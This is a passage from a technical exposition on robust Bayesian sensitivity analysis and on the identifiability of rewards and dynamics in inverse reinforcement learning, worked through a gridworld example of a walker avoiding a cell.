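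The range can be hard to compute. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, report that statisticians rarely do a global analysis, mainly because most methods have to recompute the posterior for each prior they try. Many people instead try a few alternative priors and check whether the answer changes, but they can miss a plausible prior that would change it a lot. Recomputing posteriors is especially demanding in Bayesian IRL, where even one posterior requires repeated planning.

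Odnoblyudova and colleagues propose a measure that requires less computation. They draw one set of samples from the posterior under a reference prior. At each sample, they compare the slope of the log-posterior under the reference prior with its slope under an alternative, then average the squared differences. If only the prior changes, the likelihood contributes equally to both slopes and cancels, so there is no need to solve the planning problems again. Under certain conditions, a small average guarantees that the whole posterior has changed little. However, the measure depends on the units and scales used for the unknowns, and it is harder to interpret than a range such as "between 0.75 and 0.83".

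### Choosing a set of priors

Pericchi lists four properties that Berger wanted in a set of priors. The set should be easy for people to state and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect their real uncertainty, and possible to extend to problems with many unknowns. The last requirement is hard to meet for dynamics, since even a 10×10 grid with four actions has 400 next-state distributions.

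The simplest choice is a *parametric family*, in which the prior keeps its shape while its parameters vary. The uniform prior on the share of blocked cells is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. If each parameter can instead be anything from 1/2 to 5, the estimate of b from the same 20 inspections ranges from 0.098 to 0.275. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for clinical trials, gives an example in which the program summarised two experts' opinions in one beta prior and then varied its parameters. The average estimate of the treatment's success rate ranged from 0.33 to 0.52, and the probability that the rate exceeded 30% ranged from 0.71 to 1. The paper concludes that the fine details of the prior do not drive the result. This conclusion is reasonable if the trial requires only a better than even chance that the rate exceeds 30%, but not if it requires 95% certainty.

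An *ε-contamination set* starts with a base prior π<sub>0</sub> and allows for the possibility that it is partly wrong:

π = (1 − ε)π<sub>0</sub> + εq

Here ε is the share of the prior that the observer is unsure about, and q can be any prior from a chosen class. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) considers several classes for q, from all distributions to only symmetric ones with a single peak. In the detour example, with b<sub>0</sub> = 3/22, ε = 0.1 and no restriction on q, the lowest b is 0.9 × 0.136 = 0.123 and the highest is 0.123 + 0.1 = 0.223.

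A *density-ratio* set puts lower and upper bounds on a prior's density, neither of which has to sum to one. With only two possibilities, this amounts to bounding the odds. An observer who trusts the base odds of 3 to 19 to within a factor of two gets values of b from 0.073 to 0.240.

Other sets contain every prior within a certain distance of the base prior. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the *total variation* version, in which no event's probability may differ from its base value by more than ε. Another common measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

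D(π‖π<sub>0</sub>) = Σ<sub>h</sub> π(h) log(π(h) / π<sub>0</sub>(h))

where h runs over the hypotheses. It is zero when the two priors are equal, and it becomes infinite if π gives some probability to a hypothesis that π<sub>0</sub> rules out.

Walley's approach uses sets of priors that express *near-ignorance*. The set of all priors would express complete ignorance, but it usually produces a posterior range from 0 to 1, so he looked for sets that are uninformative beforehand and still allow learning. To apply his version for counts to the floor, the observer simply adds two imaginary cells to the record without saying how many of them are blocked. Before any inspection, b could be anything between 0 and 1. After the observer finds 2 of 20 cells blocked, b lies between 2/22 and 4/22.

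All of these sets vary only b. An observer might instead be confident about how often people dislike a cell and how often cells are blocked, but unsure how the two are related. For example, if staff put barriers round wet patches, the cells people dislike are blocked more often than others. Giacomini and colleagues' survey describes sets of priors for this situation, which fix the probability of each unknown but not the relation between them. The detour example has so far assumed that dislike and blockage are independent. Without that assumption, the probability that the walker doesn't mind the cell and the cell is blocked can be anything from 0 to 3/22.

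| Set of priors around the hierarchical estimate | Range of b | Probability of dislike after one detour |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ignorance, two imaginary cells | 0.091 to 0.182 | 0.786 to 0.839 |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.123 to 0.223 | 0.764 to 0.820 |
| Density ratio, odds within a factor of two | 0.073 to 0.240 | 0.755 to 0.850 |
| Parametric, beta parameters from 1/2 to 5 | 0.098 to 0.275 | 0.738 to 0.835 |
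| Kullback–Leibler, divergence up to 0.04 | 0.050 to 0.242 | 0.754 to 0.865 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.1 | 0.036 to 0.236 | 0.757 to 0.875 |
| Relation between dislike and blockage unknown | 0.136 only | 0.739 to 0.900 |

The last row has the widest range, although b does not vary there. An observer who tested only different values of b would have missed the assumption that mattered most. Still, the probability of dislike is above 0.73 under every prior in every row, so an observer can conclude that dislike is the more likely explanation without choosing among the sets.

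### Bounds when the contamination can be anything

The ε-contamination set is popular partly because its bounds have a simple formula even when q can be any distribution at all. Peter Huber published the formula in 1973, and the derivation is short. Let L(h) be the probability of the data under hypothesis h, let m be the average of L(h) under the base prior, and let P<sub>0</sub>(A) be the posterior probability of some claim A under the base prior. With the contaminated prior, the posterior probability of A is

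[(1 − ε) m P<sub>0</sub>(A) + ε Σ<sub>h in A</sub> q(h)L(h)] / [(1 − ε) m + ε Σ<sub>h</sub> q(h)L(h)]

To make this as large as possible, put all of q on the hypothesis within A that best fits the data. To make it as small as possible, put all of q on the best-fitting hypothesis outside A. If L<sub>A</sub> and L<sub>not A</sub> are the likelihoods of those two hypotheses, the bounds are

highest = [(1 − ε) m P<sub>0</sub>(A) + ε L<sub>A</sub>] / [(1 − ε) m + ε L<sub>A</sub>]

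lowest = (1 − ε) m P<sub>0</sub>(A) / [(1 − ε) m + ε L<sub>not A</sub>]

In the detour example, each hypothesis states whether the walker dislikes the cell and whether the cell is blocked. Under the base prior, m = 0.555 and the posterior probability of dislike is 0.811. With ε = 0.1, that probability ranges from 0.688 to 0.840. The lower bound occurs when q puts all its probability on the hypothesis that the walker doesn't mind the cell and the cell is blocked, because that hypothesis makes a detour as likely as dislike does.

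This range is wider than the 0.764 to 0.820 in the table because q can now change the prior on dislike as well as the prior on the dynamics. If the observer is sure about the dynamics and contaminates only the prior on dislike, the range is 0.779 to 0.840. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, recommend separating the parts of a prior because it shows which part is responsible when a conclusion is sensitive. Here, doubt about the dynamics can lower the probability of dislike slightly more than equal doubt about dislike itself, but it can hardly raise it, because the cell is already probably open under the base prior and b has little room to fall.

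The formula's bounds widen as the ratio of the best hypothesis's likelihood to the average likelihood under the base prior grows. For one detour, this ratio is only 0.9/0.555, or about 1.6. In an example from Al-Labadi and Evans, the success rate expected under the base prior is about 0.2. If 3 of 20 trials succeed, the ratio is 1.4, and contaminating a tenth of the prior can reduce the probability of a claim by a factor of at most 1.2. If 17 of 20 succeed, the ratio is about 46,000, and the same contamination can reduce the probability by a factor of about 5,000. An observer should therefore check whether the behaviour was very improbable under the base prior before relying on a narrow range from a few similar priors.

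### Allowing every prior on what behaviour cannot reveal

Contamination treats all parts of the prior alike, but some parts need more protection than others. Watching more trips will eventually correct a poor prior about how often the walker makes the detour, but never one about why a habitual detourer makes it. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, base their method on this difference.

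The method first separates out what the data can reveal, called φ. In the detour example, φ is the walker's detour rate, which is either 0.9 or 0.1. The observer puts a single prior on φ and updates it in the usual way. For each value of φ, the observer then lists every combination of preferences and dynamics that would produce it, which is called the *identified set*. A rate of 0.9 fits a walker who dislikes the cell, whether it is open or blocked, and a walker who doesn't mind the cell when it is blocked. A rate of 0.1 fits only a walker who doesn't mind the cell when it is open.

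The observer then allows every possible way of dividing probability among the members of each identified set, and reports the lowest and highest posterior probability of the claim. These have simple forms. Writing I(φ) for the identified set,

lowest P(A) = P(every member of I(φ) satisfies A | data)

highest P(A) = P(at least one member of I(φ) satisfies A | data)

The probability of A is lowest when all the probability in each identified set is on members that don't satisfy A, which is possible unless every member satisfies it. Putting it on members that do satisfy A, where there are any, gives the highest probability.

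The probability of dislike can be anywhere from 0 to 1 if the observer knows that the walker makes the detour 90% of the time, but it is exactly 0 if the observer knows that the rate is 10%. After seeing a single detour, the observer is still unsure of the rate. Under the prior on φ implied by the hierarchical estimate, that detour raises the probability of a 90% rate from 0.57 to 0.92, so the probability of dislike can be anywhere from 0 to 0.92.

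The same data give a precise probability that the walker dislikes the cell, the cell is blocked, or both. This claim is true of every combination that produces a rate of 0.9 and false of the one that produces 0.1, and its probability is 0.92 under every prior considered. A detour is good evidence that something keeps the walker out, and the method separates this conclusion from the question of what keeps it out.

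For a numerical quantity, such as the size of a reward, Giacomini and Kitagawa average the lower and upper ends of the identified set separately over the posterior for φ and report both averages. They also define a *robust credible region*, the shortest interval that has at least a given posterior probability, such as 90%, under every choice of prior within the identified sets. They recommend reporting these results alongside an ordinary Bayesian analysis, so that readers can see how much of its answer came from the choice of prior.

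Keeping a single prior on φ also avoids a dispute about how to update a set of priors. The usual rule updates every prior in the set. Another rule, which Good also proposed, keeps only the prior that gave the data the highest probability. With b between 0.123 and 0.223, a detour is most probable when b = 0.223, so under this rule the result is 0.764. Discarding the other priors seems hasty, because b = 0.223 made the detour only 7% more probable than b = 0.123 did. When all the priors in the set share one prior on φ, they give the data the same probability, so both rules give the same result.

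### Whether the set is as arbitrary as a prior

Critics can reply that robust Bayes only moves the arbitrary choice. An observer who cannot justify b = 0.136 may be no better able to justify ε = 0.1. The set's sharp cutoff is also hard to justify, because it treats b = 0.223 as reasonable and b = 0.224 as unreasonable. A more traditional Bayesian would say that an observer who finds some values in the set more plausible than others should put a prior over the set and average, which gives a single number again. Averaging evenly over b from 0.123 to 0.223 gives a probability of dislike of about 0.79.

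The objection is partly right, but the observer doesn't have to settle on one set. They can report how the range grows with ε. With ε at 0.2, the probability of dislike is between 0.72 and 0.83, and with ε at 0.5, between 0.62 and 0.85. Even at ε = 1, when b can be anything, it stays between 0.5 and 0.9. A reader can then choose ε, and can see that no choice makes indifference to the cell more likely than dislike. Averaging is right if the observer has a view about which values are more plausible. If they don't, the even weighting is another prior they can't justify, and a reader can't tell that from the resulting 0.79.

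Knowledge about the problem can also help set the size of the range. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) says that guidelines for reporting Bayesian analyses routinely call for a check on the prior. It advises choosing a range of settings that covers plausible priors but excludes those that contradict what researchers expect.

*Estimation under Ambiguity* offers a more systematic procedure. Giacomini and colleagues note that researchers often know too little to justify a single prior on the unrevealed part, but that allowing every prior discards what they do know. They therefore start with a benchmark prior inside each identified set and allow all priors within a Kullback–Leibler divergence λ of it. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. As λ grows, the range widens towards the one from Giacomini and Kitagawa's method, provided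 that the benchmark rules nothing out.

λ means little on its own, so the observer chooses it by working backwards from a quantity they can judge. The hierarchical estimate implies that 88% of walkers with a detour rate of 0.9 dislike the cell. Suppose the observer believes, from people they have known, that the true share of these walkers is between 78% and 96%. That corresponds to λ = 0.04. To get the priors at the two ends of the range, the observer multiplies the benchmark probability of each hypothesis by exp(f/κ) for the highest value and by exp(−f/κ) for the lowest, then rescales. f is 1 if the walker dislikes the cell and 0 otherwise, and κ is a number, found separately for each end, that makes the divergence from the benchmark exactly λ. After one detour, the resulting probability of dislike is between 0.72 and 0.89. This range is much more useful than 0 to 0.92, and the observer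 can explain where it came from.

The 2021 survey by Giacomini and colleagues describes another compromise, which averages a model with one prior and a model that allows all priors. An observer who gives 80% weight to the benchmark prior and 20% to the model that allows all priors would report a range of 0.65 to 0.83 after one detour. The weight is easy to understand, but the observer still has to choose it.

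### Whether wide ranges are useful

An observer who has watched someone avoid a cell for a year may still report a range from 0 to 1. Supporters of robust Bayes argue that this range, though it seems uninformative, is wide because the observations do not settle the question, and that a single number would hide this. Giacomini and Kitagawa illustrate this with a standard model of how the economy responds to changes in monetary policy. Economists often restrict such models only by assuming the direction of certain effects, and then add a conventional prior to get an answer. When Giacomini and Kitagawa allowed every prior that fitted the restrictions, all their 90% robust credible regions included zero. With restrictions on direction alone, the standard results had depended largely on the conventional prior.

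Comparing the width of the range with and without an assumption also shows how much that assumption contributes. In the detour example, suppose the walker is well informed and makes the detour 90% of the time. Learning that the cell is open is then enough to narrow the range from anything between 0 and 1 to the single value 1. When the range is wide, an observer may therefore learn more by checking the floor than by continuing to watch the walker.

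It is harder to accept that evidence can make a range wider, an effect called *dilation*. Before the walker moves, the probability of dislike is exactly 0.5 whatever b is. Suppose the observer allows every b from 0 to 1. If the walker makes the detour, the range becomes 0.5 to 0.9. If the walker goes straight through the cell or at least tries to, the probability of dislike is

0.1 / (1 − 0.8b)

which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The observer thus knows in advance that watching will replace a precise probability with a vague one, whichever way the walker goes.

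Before the trip, b has no bearing on whether the walker dislikes the cell. Afterwards, the observer needs b to interpret what they saw, so their ignorance of b widens the range. They have still learned something, because a detour rules out every probability below 0.5 and the direct route rules out every probability above it. Dilation therefore shows that the width of a range is a poor measure of how much an observer has learned.

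### Whether worst cases are too unstable to report

The most technical objection is that the worst prior in a set can be so extreme that the range becomes meaningless. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) begins with an example in which a small error in the assumptions produces only a small error in the answer. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads, so the probability that it is the unfair coin is 0.91. If the other coins actually land heads only 49% of the time, the correct probability is 0.93.

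They then show that this stability can disappear when observations are decimal numbers instead of heads or tails. The longer *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) gives the example of someone estimating the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. The set of priors fixes the person's beliefs about the distribution's average, spread and any finite number of similar features, and leaves everything else open. As the measurements become more precise, the lowest estimate from these priors approaches 0 and the highest approaches 1, however much data the person has.

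The cause is a narrow gap in one model. Suppose two models make almost identical predictions, and a single observation falls at 0.5. The first model makes observations near 0.5 about as likely as one would expect, and leads to an estimate of about 0.5. The second makes observations within a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less likely if a certain parameter is below 0.999. Under that model, the observation can be explained almost only by a parameter above 0.999, so the estimate is close to 1. Narrowing the gap brings the two models as close together as one likes without changing either estimate, as long as the measurement is precise enough to fall inside the gap.

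Owhadi and colleagues answer the natural objection that such a model can be dismissed because someone designed it around the data. They argue that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis, including the q in Huber's formula, depends on the data, and that there is no obvious point at which it depends on them too much. They add that these priors are not isolated cases, because their number grows with the number of observations. They also describe a conflict between stability and learning. If every model gave the data the same probability, no prior could produce a surprising answer, but nobody would learn anything from the data.

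In an update on a philosophy of statistics blog, Owhadi and Scovel discussed possible remedies with other statisticians. David Rohde suggested dividing the possible observations into a few intervals. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this restores stability if the intervals are coarse enough, though it limits how closely the estimate can approach the truth. Christian Hennig argued, about a related result, that people can simply avoid priors that look silly, such as one that gives zero probability to the neighbourhood of a value they take seriously. Owhadi and Scovel accepted this when the possible values are bounded and the model contains the truth, but replied that even a smooth and sensible prior can be unstable when the model is wrong.

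The instability does not affect the ranges in the detour example, because the observer records only whether the walker went round. Owhadi and colleagues confirm that Bayesian answers are stable when there are finitely many possible observations, or when finitely many parameters describe the whole set of priors. Gridworld results are similarly stable unless the grid is extremely fine.

The problem could arise for robots and cars, which move through continuous space. Suppose the observer records the walker's position to a fraction of a millimetre, and every dynamics model in which the avoided cell is open is altered by adding a microscopic gap at the exact points where the walker's feet landed. The altered models would be practically indistinguishable from the originals, yet the footprints would be strong evidence that the cell is blocked. Adding the gaps to the models in which the cell is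 blocked would instead make the same footprints strong evidence that it is open. The probability of dislike could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the same range as if the observer had known nothing about the floor. It could not fall outside that range, because the gaps change the dynamics but not the prior on dislike. The observer can remove the problem by recording only which cell each step landed in, since the exact position of a foot has no bearing on why the walker went round.

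## Does more behaviour remove the dependence on the prior?

In most problems, an observer can narrow a wide range of answers by watching longer, because the prior enters the calculation once, while every new observation adds another factor to the likelihood. Suppose the walker makes the detour on either 90% or 10% of trips, and one observer gives the higher rate a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.01. Each detour multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 9, and each attempt to go straight through divides them by 9. After nine detours in ten trips, both observers are more than 99.999% sure of the higher rate.

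We cannot learn why the walker makes the detour from more of the same choices, since each choice is equally probable whether the walker dislikes the cell or finds it blocked. Giacomini and Kitagawa use the term *unrevisable* for the part of a prior that divides probability within an identified set, because that part matters as much after endless data as it did at the start.

### The detour example with unlimited data

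Suppose a camera shows which way the walker sets off, but not whether a step towards the avoided cell succeeds. If the observer has seen D more detours than attempts to go straight through, Bayes' theorem gives

P(disliked | D) = 1 / (1 + b + (1 − b) / 9<sup>D</sup>)

With D = 1 this is the formula for a single detour. As D grows, the last term vanishes and the probability tends to 1 / (1 + b), which still depends on b.

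| Prior | b | One detour | Two detours | Unlimited detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, five next states | 0.94 | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Map shows a probable wall | 0.90 | 0.523 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Sparse limit | 0.80 | 0.549 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| Hierarchical | 0.14 | 0.811 | 0.872 | 0.880 |
| Map shows a clear cell | 0.02 | 0.886 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

These observers disagree more after watching unlimited trips than after watching one, with the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities growing from 0.37 to 0.46. Nearly all of the learning happens in the first two detours. The ε-contamination range around the hierarchical estimate also rises and widens. With ε = 0.1, it goes from 0.764 to 0.820 after one detour to 0.818 to 0.891 after unlimited detours.

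Recording more trips can distinguish a dislike from a wall only if the observer knows in advance how strong a dislike would be. If the observer knew that one would lead to detours on 90% of trips and the other on 93%, they could tell the two apart after enough trips. An observer who doesn't know the strength can always find one that matches the recorded rate, and the same is true of far more complicated behaviour.

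### A reward for every set of dynamics

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, any transition function T, and any function V that assigns a number to each state. Define the reward function

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ<sub>s'</sub> T(s'|s,a) V(s')

An agent with this reward function who plans with T will follow exactly the policy π. To see this, put R into the planning equation for Q. The terms containing T cancel, leaving

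Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s)

The smoothed maximum of these Q-values is

log Σ<sub>a</sub> exp Q(s,a) = V(s) + log Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a|s) = V(s)

because the probabilities of the actions sum to one. So the V chosen at the start really is the agent's value function, and the agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which is π(a|s). The planning equations have only one solution, so the agent cannot end up with another policy.

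Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this result and its converse, that every reward function producing the policy has this form. They treat the dynamics as known, so the ambiguity they describe is in V alone. But the theorem holds for every T, so an observer who doesn't know the dynamics can find rewards that fit perfectly under each candidate. If rewards are unrestricted, the observer therefore can't rule out any dynamics from choices alone.

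In the detour example, suppose the whole detour counts as one action and γ = 0.8. If being on the far side is worth 10 and being at the start is worth 4.5, the formula gives the first two rows of this table.

| State of the cell | Reward for heading through | Reward for going round | Probability of a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | −5.8 | −3.6 | 0.9 |
| Blocked | −1.4 | −3.6 | 0.9 |
| Open | −1.4 | −3.6 | 0.1 |

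If the cell is open, the walker must find it more unpleasant than the long way round. If it is blocked, heading for it can be a poor choice even if it is less unpleasant than going round, because the walker ends up back at the start. The third row shows what happens if someone removes the obstacle in the second row. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards which fit equally well under one set of dynamics can predict different behaviour under another. If nothing on the floor changes, both explanations give the same forecast of tomorrow's trip.

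Setting V to zero everywhere gives an even simpler reward, log π(a|s), which is −2.3 for heading through and −0.1 for going round. T drops out of the formula, so this reward fits the choices under any dynamics. It describes an agent who cares about the actions themselves and not about where they lead. Few people choose routes this way, but the observed choices can't rule it out.

On a 10×10 grid with four actions, a complete record of the policy supplies 300 independent numbers, three for each cell. The reward function has 400 unknowns, so even with known dynamics 100 remain free, one value of V per cell. If the dynamics are also unknown, the transition function adds as many as 39,600 more. Rawat and Rust also treat the discount factor as unknown, and conclude that a policy does not determine the reward, transition function and discount factor together without further restrictions. *Fast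 Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for known dynamics to continuous spaces, where two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable. One is *potential shaping*, which is the same freedom to choose V, and the other is any change to rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

Observers sometimes learn about the dynamics from choices alone, as when a single detour raised the probability of a blocked cell from 0.20 to 0.31. That learning came entirely from the prior on rewards, which gave a probability of 0.5 that the walker dislikes the cell. Even after unlimited detours, the probability that the cell is blocked reaches only 0.33 under that prior. It reaches 0.71 for an observer who thinks one walker in ten dislikes such a cell, and 0.22 for one who thinks nine in ten do. In a joint method, the choice of reward features may hide this dependence.

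### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

The result so far assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. A planner can include false beliefs about the dynamics, impatience, forgetfulness or any other bias. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function fit that policy.

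Any reward function does, because some planner ignores its reward and produces the observed policy anyway. This is unsurprising, and the usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity makes things worse. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

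- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes whatever is most rewarding at once, with a reward of 1 for exactly what the person does
- a planner that takes whatever is *least* rewarding at once, with a reward of −1 for exactly what the person does

A sensible account of someone's aims and biases takes more space to write down. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds hardly any length, so a simplicity prior also barely distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite. The argument is partly informal, since a program's length depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the right answer is shortest. But it is hard to see how anyone would find that language without already knowing the answer.

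Observing a person in more environments may not help with this ambiguity. A person who perfectly maximises a reward acts the same in every environment as one who perfectly minimises its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that the observer can't derive from observation. One such assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which excludes a planner that minimises its reward. If the observer also assumes that the agent understands its surroundings, evidence can reduce the remaining ambiguity.

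Some perverse explanations become possible again if the agent can have false beliefs. Someone who turns left every day and arrives at the canteen might be trying to avoid it, believing it lies to the right. This is implausible because people notice where they end up, but the observer has to include that judgement about how people form beliefs in the prior on T<sub>A</sub>.

### Seeing someone try the avoided action

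The table of unlimited detours is for a camera that couldn't see the cell. If the camera shows a walker getting through the cell, b stops mattering, just as it stopped mattering when one of ten trips included a slip.

Cao and colleagues point out that a Boltzmann-rational agent eventually takes every action. If the agent can get from any state to any other, an infinite record of its behaviour contains every transition infinitely often, and counting them recovers the true dynamics. In that sense, unlimited behaviour removes the dependence on a prior over T.

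The wait can be very long, though. If the Q-value of heading through were 10 below that of going round, instead of 2.2, the walker would head through once in about 22,000 trips. At two trips a day, that is about once in 30 years, so a theorem about unlimited data is of little use to an observer with a month of recordings.

Counting also reveals only the true dynamics, not an agent's mistaken beliefs about them. Even when the agent's beliefs are correct, the value function remains undetermined. An observer who knows that the cell is open can tell that the walker prefers to go round it, but not whether the walker dislikes the cell itself or passing a colleague's desk just beyond it. Cao and colleagues trace this ambiguity to Q, which adds the immediate reward for an action to the value of the state it leads to.

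Observing more people in the same environment can help if they do something new. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study the set of rewards that fit several imperfect demonstrators, given known dynamics and an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow. They prove that it shrinks if a new demonstrator spends a share α of their time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator has tried, and falls short of the best by less than α divided by the number of pairs already covered. With 50 pairs covered and α = 0.1, the new demonstrator must come within 0.002 of the best, with rewards scaled to add up to 1. The set can also shrink when this condition isn't met.

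A constant reward function satisfies all these constraints, since it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues have to exclude such solutions by other means. Their set of rewards is also for a single transition function T, so an observer who doesn't know the dynamics has a different set for each possible T.

### Watching the same agent in another environment

Changing the dynamics can resolve the ambiguity that remains after unlimited observation under the original dynamics, provided that the walker notices the change. Suppose that after unlimited watching, someone clears the cell in full view of the walker, so that only dislike still makes a detour likely. Three more detours then raise the probability of dislike from 0.516 to 0.999 for the observer with the flat prior, and from 0.880 to above 0.999 for the one with the hierarchical prior. If the walker instead goes straight through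 three times, both probabilities fall to 0.01 or below.

Cao and colleagues give the general result. Write π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> for the same agent's policies under two known transition functions T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub>, and V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> for the value functions. Subtracting one policy equation from the other removes the reward:

log π<sub>1</sub>(a|s) − log π<sub>2</sub>(a|s) = V<sub>2</sub>(s) − V<sub>1</sub>(s) + γ Σ<sub>s'</sub> [T<sub>1</sub>(s'|s,a) V<sub>1</sub>(s') − T<sub>2</sub>(s'|s,a) V<sub>2</sub>(s')]

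There is one such equation for every state and action, and the only unknowns are the two value functions. On the 10×10 grid this makes 400 equations in 200 unknowns. If the actions' effects differ enough between the environments, the equations determine a value function and hence the reward, both up to a constant. A change in the agent's discount factor can serve the same purpose as a change in environment. Even when two nearly identical environments satisfy the theorem's conditions, small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the related case of different experts who share a reward function but face different dynamics.

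The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same kinds of cell in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, the second layout leaves strictly more reward functions possible than the first. A reward learned in the first layout works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

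Villin and colleagues measured how much it helps to observe behaviour in different environments when a program can choose which ones. They scored each inferred reward by its worst result across 1,000 new environments, where lower is better. In one experiment, the program had ten environments that differed from each other to about the same degree. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, the score was 0.182. Cycling through all ten lowered it to 0.032, and choosing the most informative lowered it to 0.029, so nearly all of the gain came from variety. Choosing well mattered much more when some of the ten were close copies and others were unusual. The scores were then 0.244 for a single environment, 0.196 for cycling and 0.126 for choosing the most informative.

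They also used 100 random mazes with three goals each. When the program chose the mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through them reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable cells is better than another. Some features of the reward had no effect on behaviour in any available environment, so no number of demonstrations could reveal them. Both the program and the expert knew the dynamics throughout, so these results show how to resolve an ambiguous reward but not how to discover an unknown wall.

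### Restricting the reward or the dynamics

If the observer can't change the environment, they can allow fewer explanations of the behaviour. Economists often assume that the reward depends on a handful of parameters, or that they know the reward for one *anchor action* in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which the anchor action was to stop reading, and its reward was set to zero. Given the dynamics, an anchor in each state is exactly enough to determine all the other rewards. The model fits the behaviour perfectly even if the anchor is wrong, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the anchor is right. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among rewards that vary over time by preferring sparse or low-rank ones, which is another prior on rewards.

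In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) inferred rewards and mistaken beliefs together, using few parameters. They simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can open a box, move, wait or rest in the middle. It understands how the task works but has some of the numbers wrong. For example, food in the first box appears with probability 0.15 per step and vanishes with probability 0.05, but the animal believes these are 0.20 and 0.10.

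The program had to find six numbers describing the animal's beliefs, together with the cost of opening a box, the cost of travel and the reward for resting. It alternated between estimating what the animal believed at each moment and adjusting the parameters to make the animal's actions more probable. Wu and colleagues report that this method recovered both the beliefs and the rewards.

This was possible because the same few parameters affect many different decisions in the foraging task. A belief that food soon vanishes changes how long the animal waits and which light it trusts, while a strong aversion to travel changes when it switches boxes. Having few parameters is not enough on its own. The detour example has only two unknowns, each with two values, but no amount of watching separates them because the walker makes a single decision, which dislike and blockage affect in the same way.

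An assumption that ties the avoided cell to others can make up for the missing decisions. Suppose the cell is wet, and the observer assumes that a walker who dislikes one wet cell dislikes them all. If the walker regularly crosses another wet cell, the detour must be due to an obstacle. That conclusion could be wrong if the avoided cell differs in some other way, such as having a dog in it. Wu and colleagues' test also depended on an assumption, because they gave their program the right list of parameters and tested it on an agent they had built from the same list. Real animals may be wrong about things the list leaves out.

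### Tasks with a known goal

An observer who knows what an agent wants can infer the dynamics it believes in, as with the doctors' choices of treatment. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used this approach with professional tennis players. The researchers assumed each server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what the servers believed about the effects of aiming in different directions.

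Reddy and colleagues infer a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then hold those beliefs fixed while inferring what the person wants in a new task. In a simulated gridworld, this method recovered rewards much more accurately than a version of SERD that estimated rewards and believed dynamics together. The joint version still did better than chance, and Reddy and colleagues connect its difficulties with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

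Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play nine versions of Lunar Lander that differed in where the player had to land. Their program searched over seven physical settings, including engine power and game speed, for a game in which the players' actions would have made sense. The game it found was slower than the real one. To test this result, they had a computer translate the controls. When a player pressed a button, the computer predicted what would have happened in the slower game, then took the real action that came closest to that outcome. Players succeeded at landing significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

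The improvement shows that the inferred dynamics were useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed them. Conference referees of Reddy and colleagues' paper asked how one could get people to pursue a specified reward outside a game, and what would happen if their beliefs changed as they practised. One asked whether errors might come from having too little time to choose well, which is hard to rule out here because a player with slow reactions would also play as though the game were slower. Another thought the comparison with ordinary IRL was unfair because the methods make different assumptions. The human study also did not test whether the program could infer an unknown goal. Adding a simple one, such as hovering, would have helped, as a referee suggested.

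Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would need a better way of constraining beliefs if the dynamics had many more parameters. Asking for a wider range of tasks is one possibility. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how far this can go with an agent that accepts any goal the observer sets. They ask it to choose between two incompatible goals, and its choice indicates which it is more likely to achieve. Many such choices determine the probability P of any given transition to within

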